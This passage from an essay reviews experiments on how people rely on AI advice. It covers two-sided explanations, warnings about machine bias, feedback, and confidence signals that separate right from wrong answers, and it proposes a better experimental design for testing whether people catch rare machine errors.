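Presenting arguments for both sides also leaves more of the judgement to the reader. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, readers given both sides were more accurate than those given a one-sided explanation on claims ChatGPT had got wrong (56 per cent against 35), but less accurate on claims it had got right (73 per cent against 87). If these rates held for other models, the one-sided explanation would give higher average accuracy whenever the machine was right more than 60 per cent of the time. At exactly 60 per cent, losing 14 points on 60 claims in every 100 cancels gaining 21 points on the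 other 40. Nearly any machine worth consulting is more accurate than that, so the two-sided version would make sense only where accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

A warning takes much less effort. Vicente and Matute asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, where the diagnosis depended on which colour of cell was in the majority. A simulated machine gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 samples, always those with the same narrow majority. In the first experiment, students made errors on 13 per cent of these samples if they were told that 20 per cent of the machine's recommendations were wrong, 20 per cent if they were told that 80 per cent were correct, and 29 per cent if they were told neither. This last group followed the machine into its errors despite knowing roughly how often it was wrong. They later estimated its error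 rate at 22 per cent, close to the true 17.

A general warning that such systems can be biased and make mistakes also worked in the second experiment, where errors fell from about 30 to 17 per cent. It made little difference in the third, where people made errors on 32 per cent of the misleading samples with the warning and 35 per cent without it, while people who had no machine made errors on only 4 per cent. After the researchers switched the machine off, the warned group's errors fell to 15 per cent and the unwarned group's to 24, so the warning may have stopped some people from adopting the machine's bias. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

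People also learn from being told the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received this feedback adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy after only a few rounds. But the paper notes that people mostly consult language models about things they do not know, and that feedback on financial or dietary advice may come late. People who learn that a machine is unreliable also still have to work out which of its answers to reject.

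A signal attached to each answer could show people when the machine is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people benefit when a machine's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the answers perfectly. The scores can do this without being accurate as percentages. A machine that reports 90 per cent confidence when it is right and 80 per cent when it is wrong is overconfident, but a user who learns the pattern can catch every mistake.

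In the experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations and judged which of four colours had the most dots. They then saw a machine's answer and its confidence, and could revise their own.

| Machine's accuracy | How well its confidence separated right from wrong | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

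The less accurate machine with an excellent signal helped people more than the more accurate machine with any of three weaker signals. This is the most encouraging result of any remedy here, because people using the machine did better than either the machine or people alone. They could still have done better. The fourth group was right 53 per cent of the time unaided, so if its mistakes were unrelated to the machine's, people who used the signal perfectly would have scored about 84 per cent (66 + 0.34 × 53).

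Such a machine is hard to build. Li and Steyvers explain that developers can often correct overconfident percentages after training, but that making confidence better separate right answers from wrong ones typically means changing the model's design or training. Their participants also learned the right answer after every animation, which would have taught them how much to rely on the confidence signal. Raees and Papangelis reviewed an experiment in which showing a machine's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. A confidence score is least likely to help when the error comes from the data, as with asthma in the pneumonia records, because the model may assign high confidence to a pattern that is really there.

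### What the results mean for refuting and checking

Srinivasan and colleagues hold that a person who refutes an explanation must have understood it. These experiments do not contradict that, but they show that a bank cannot count on its staff to refute the machine when it is wrong. ChatGPT's explanations were definite enough to be wrong, as Michie wanted, yet people still accepted most of the wrong ones. When people who saw only the explanations rejected a wrong one, their most common reason (40.7 per cent of cases) was that it contradicted itself, for instance by calling a claim false and then listing facts that supported it. A newer model that writes better would contradict itself less, so its mistakes, though rarer, may be harder to refute.

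The results also cast some doubt on the view that people need explanations they can check. The tissue samples were very easy to check, since people without a machine got 96 per cent of the misleading ones right, yet people with the machine accepted about a third of its errors. People who could check ChatGPT's explanation against Wikipedia passages did worse on its errors than people who had only the passages, although with groups this small the difference may be chance. Fok and Weld could reply that even a quick check takes some effort, and that participants in the last two tissue experiments lost no money by accepting a wrong answer, because their fee was fixed. The maze experiments support this, because people accepted fewer errors when correct answers paid more. If so, making checks easy is not enough, and a hospital that relies on checking should make certain checks compulsory instead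 of trusting people to think of them.

A better experiment would use professionals, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on people without relevant expertise. One group would see only the machine's answer. The researchers would also vary separately whether the answer was right and whether the explanation was sound, which neither Si and colleagues nor He and colleagues did. They would ask only half the participants for their own answer first, and for that half they would report how often people correctly switched to the machine's answer and how often they correctly resisted it. For all participants, they would report how often people ended up with the right answer when the machine was wrong.

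Errors in the experiment should also be as rare as they are in practice, which makes it expensive to run. If a machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a radiologist has to read 600 images to meet 12 errors, whereas Dratsch and colleagues included 12 errors in 40 images. A hospital could run such an experiment by planting errors in routine work over several months and revealing each one before it affected a patient.

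If explanations increased correct switching without reducing correct resistance, people would be using them to judge the machine's answers. If switching rose and resistance fell, as in the loan officer example, the explanations would mainly be persuading people, and accuracy would improve only if the machine was right more often than they were. Refuting and checking would pass the test only if people caught more of the rare errors in the time they normally have for a case.
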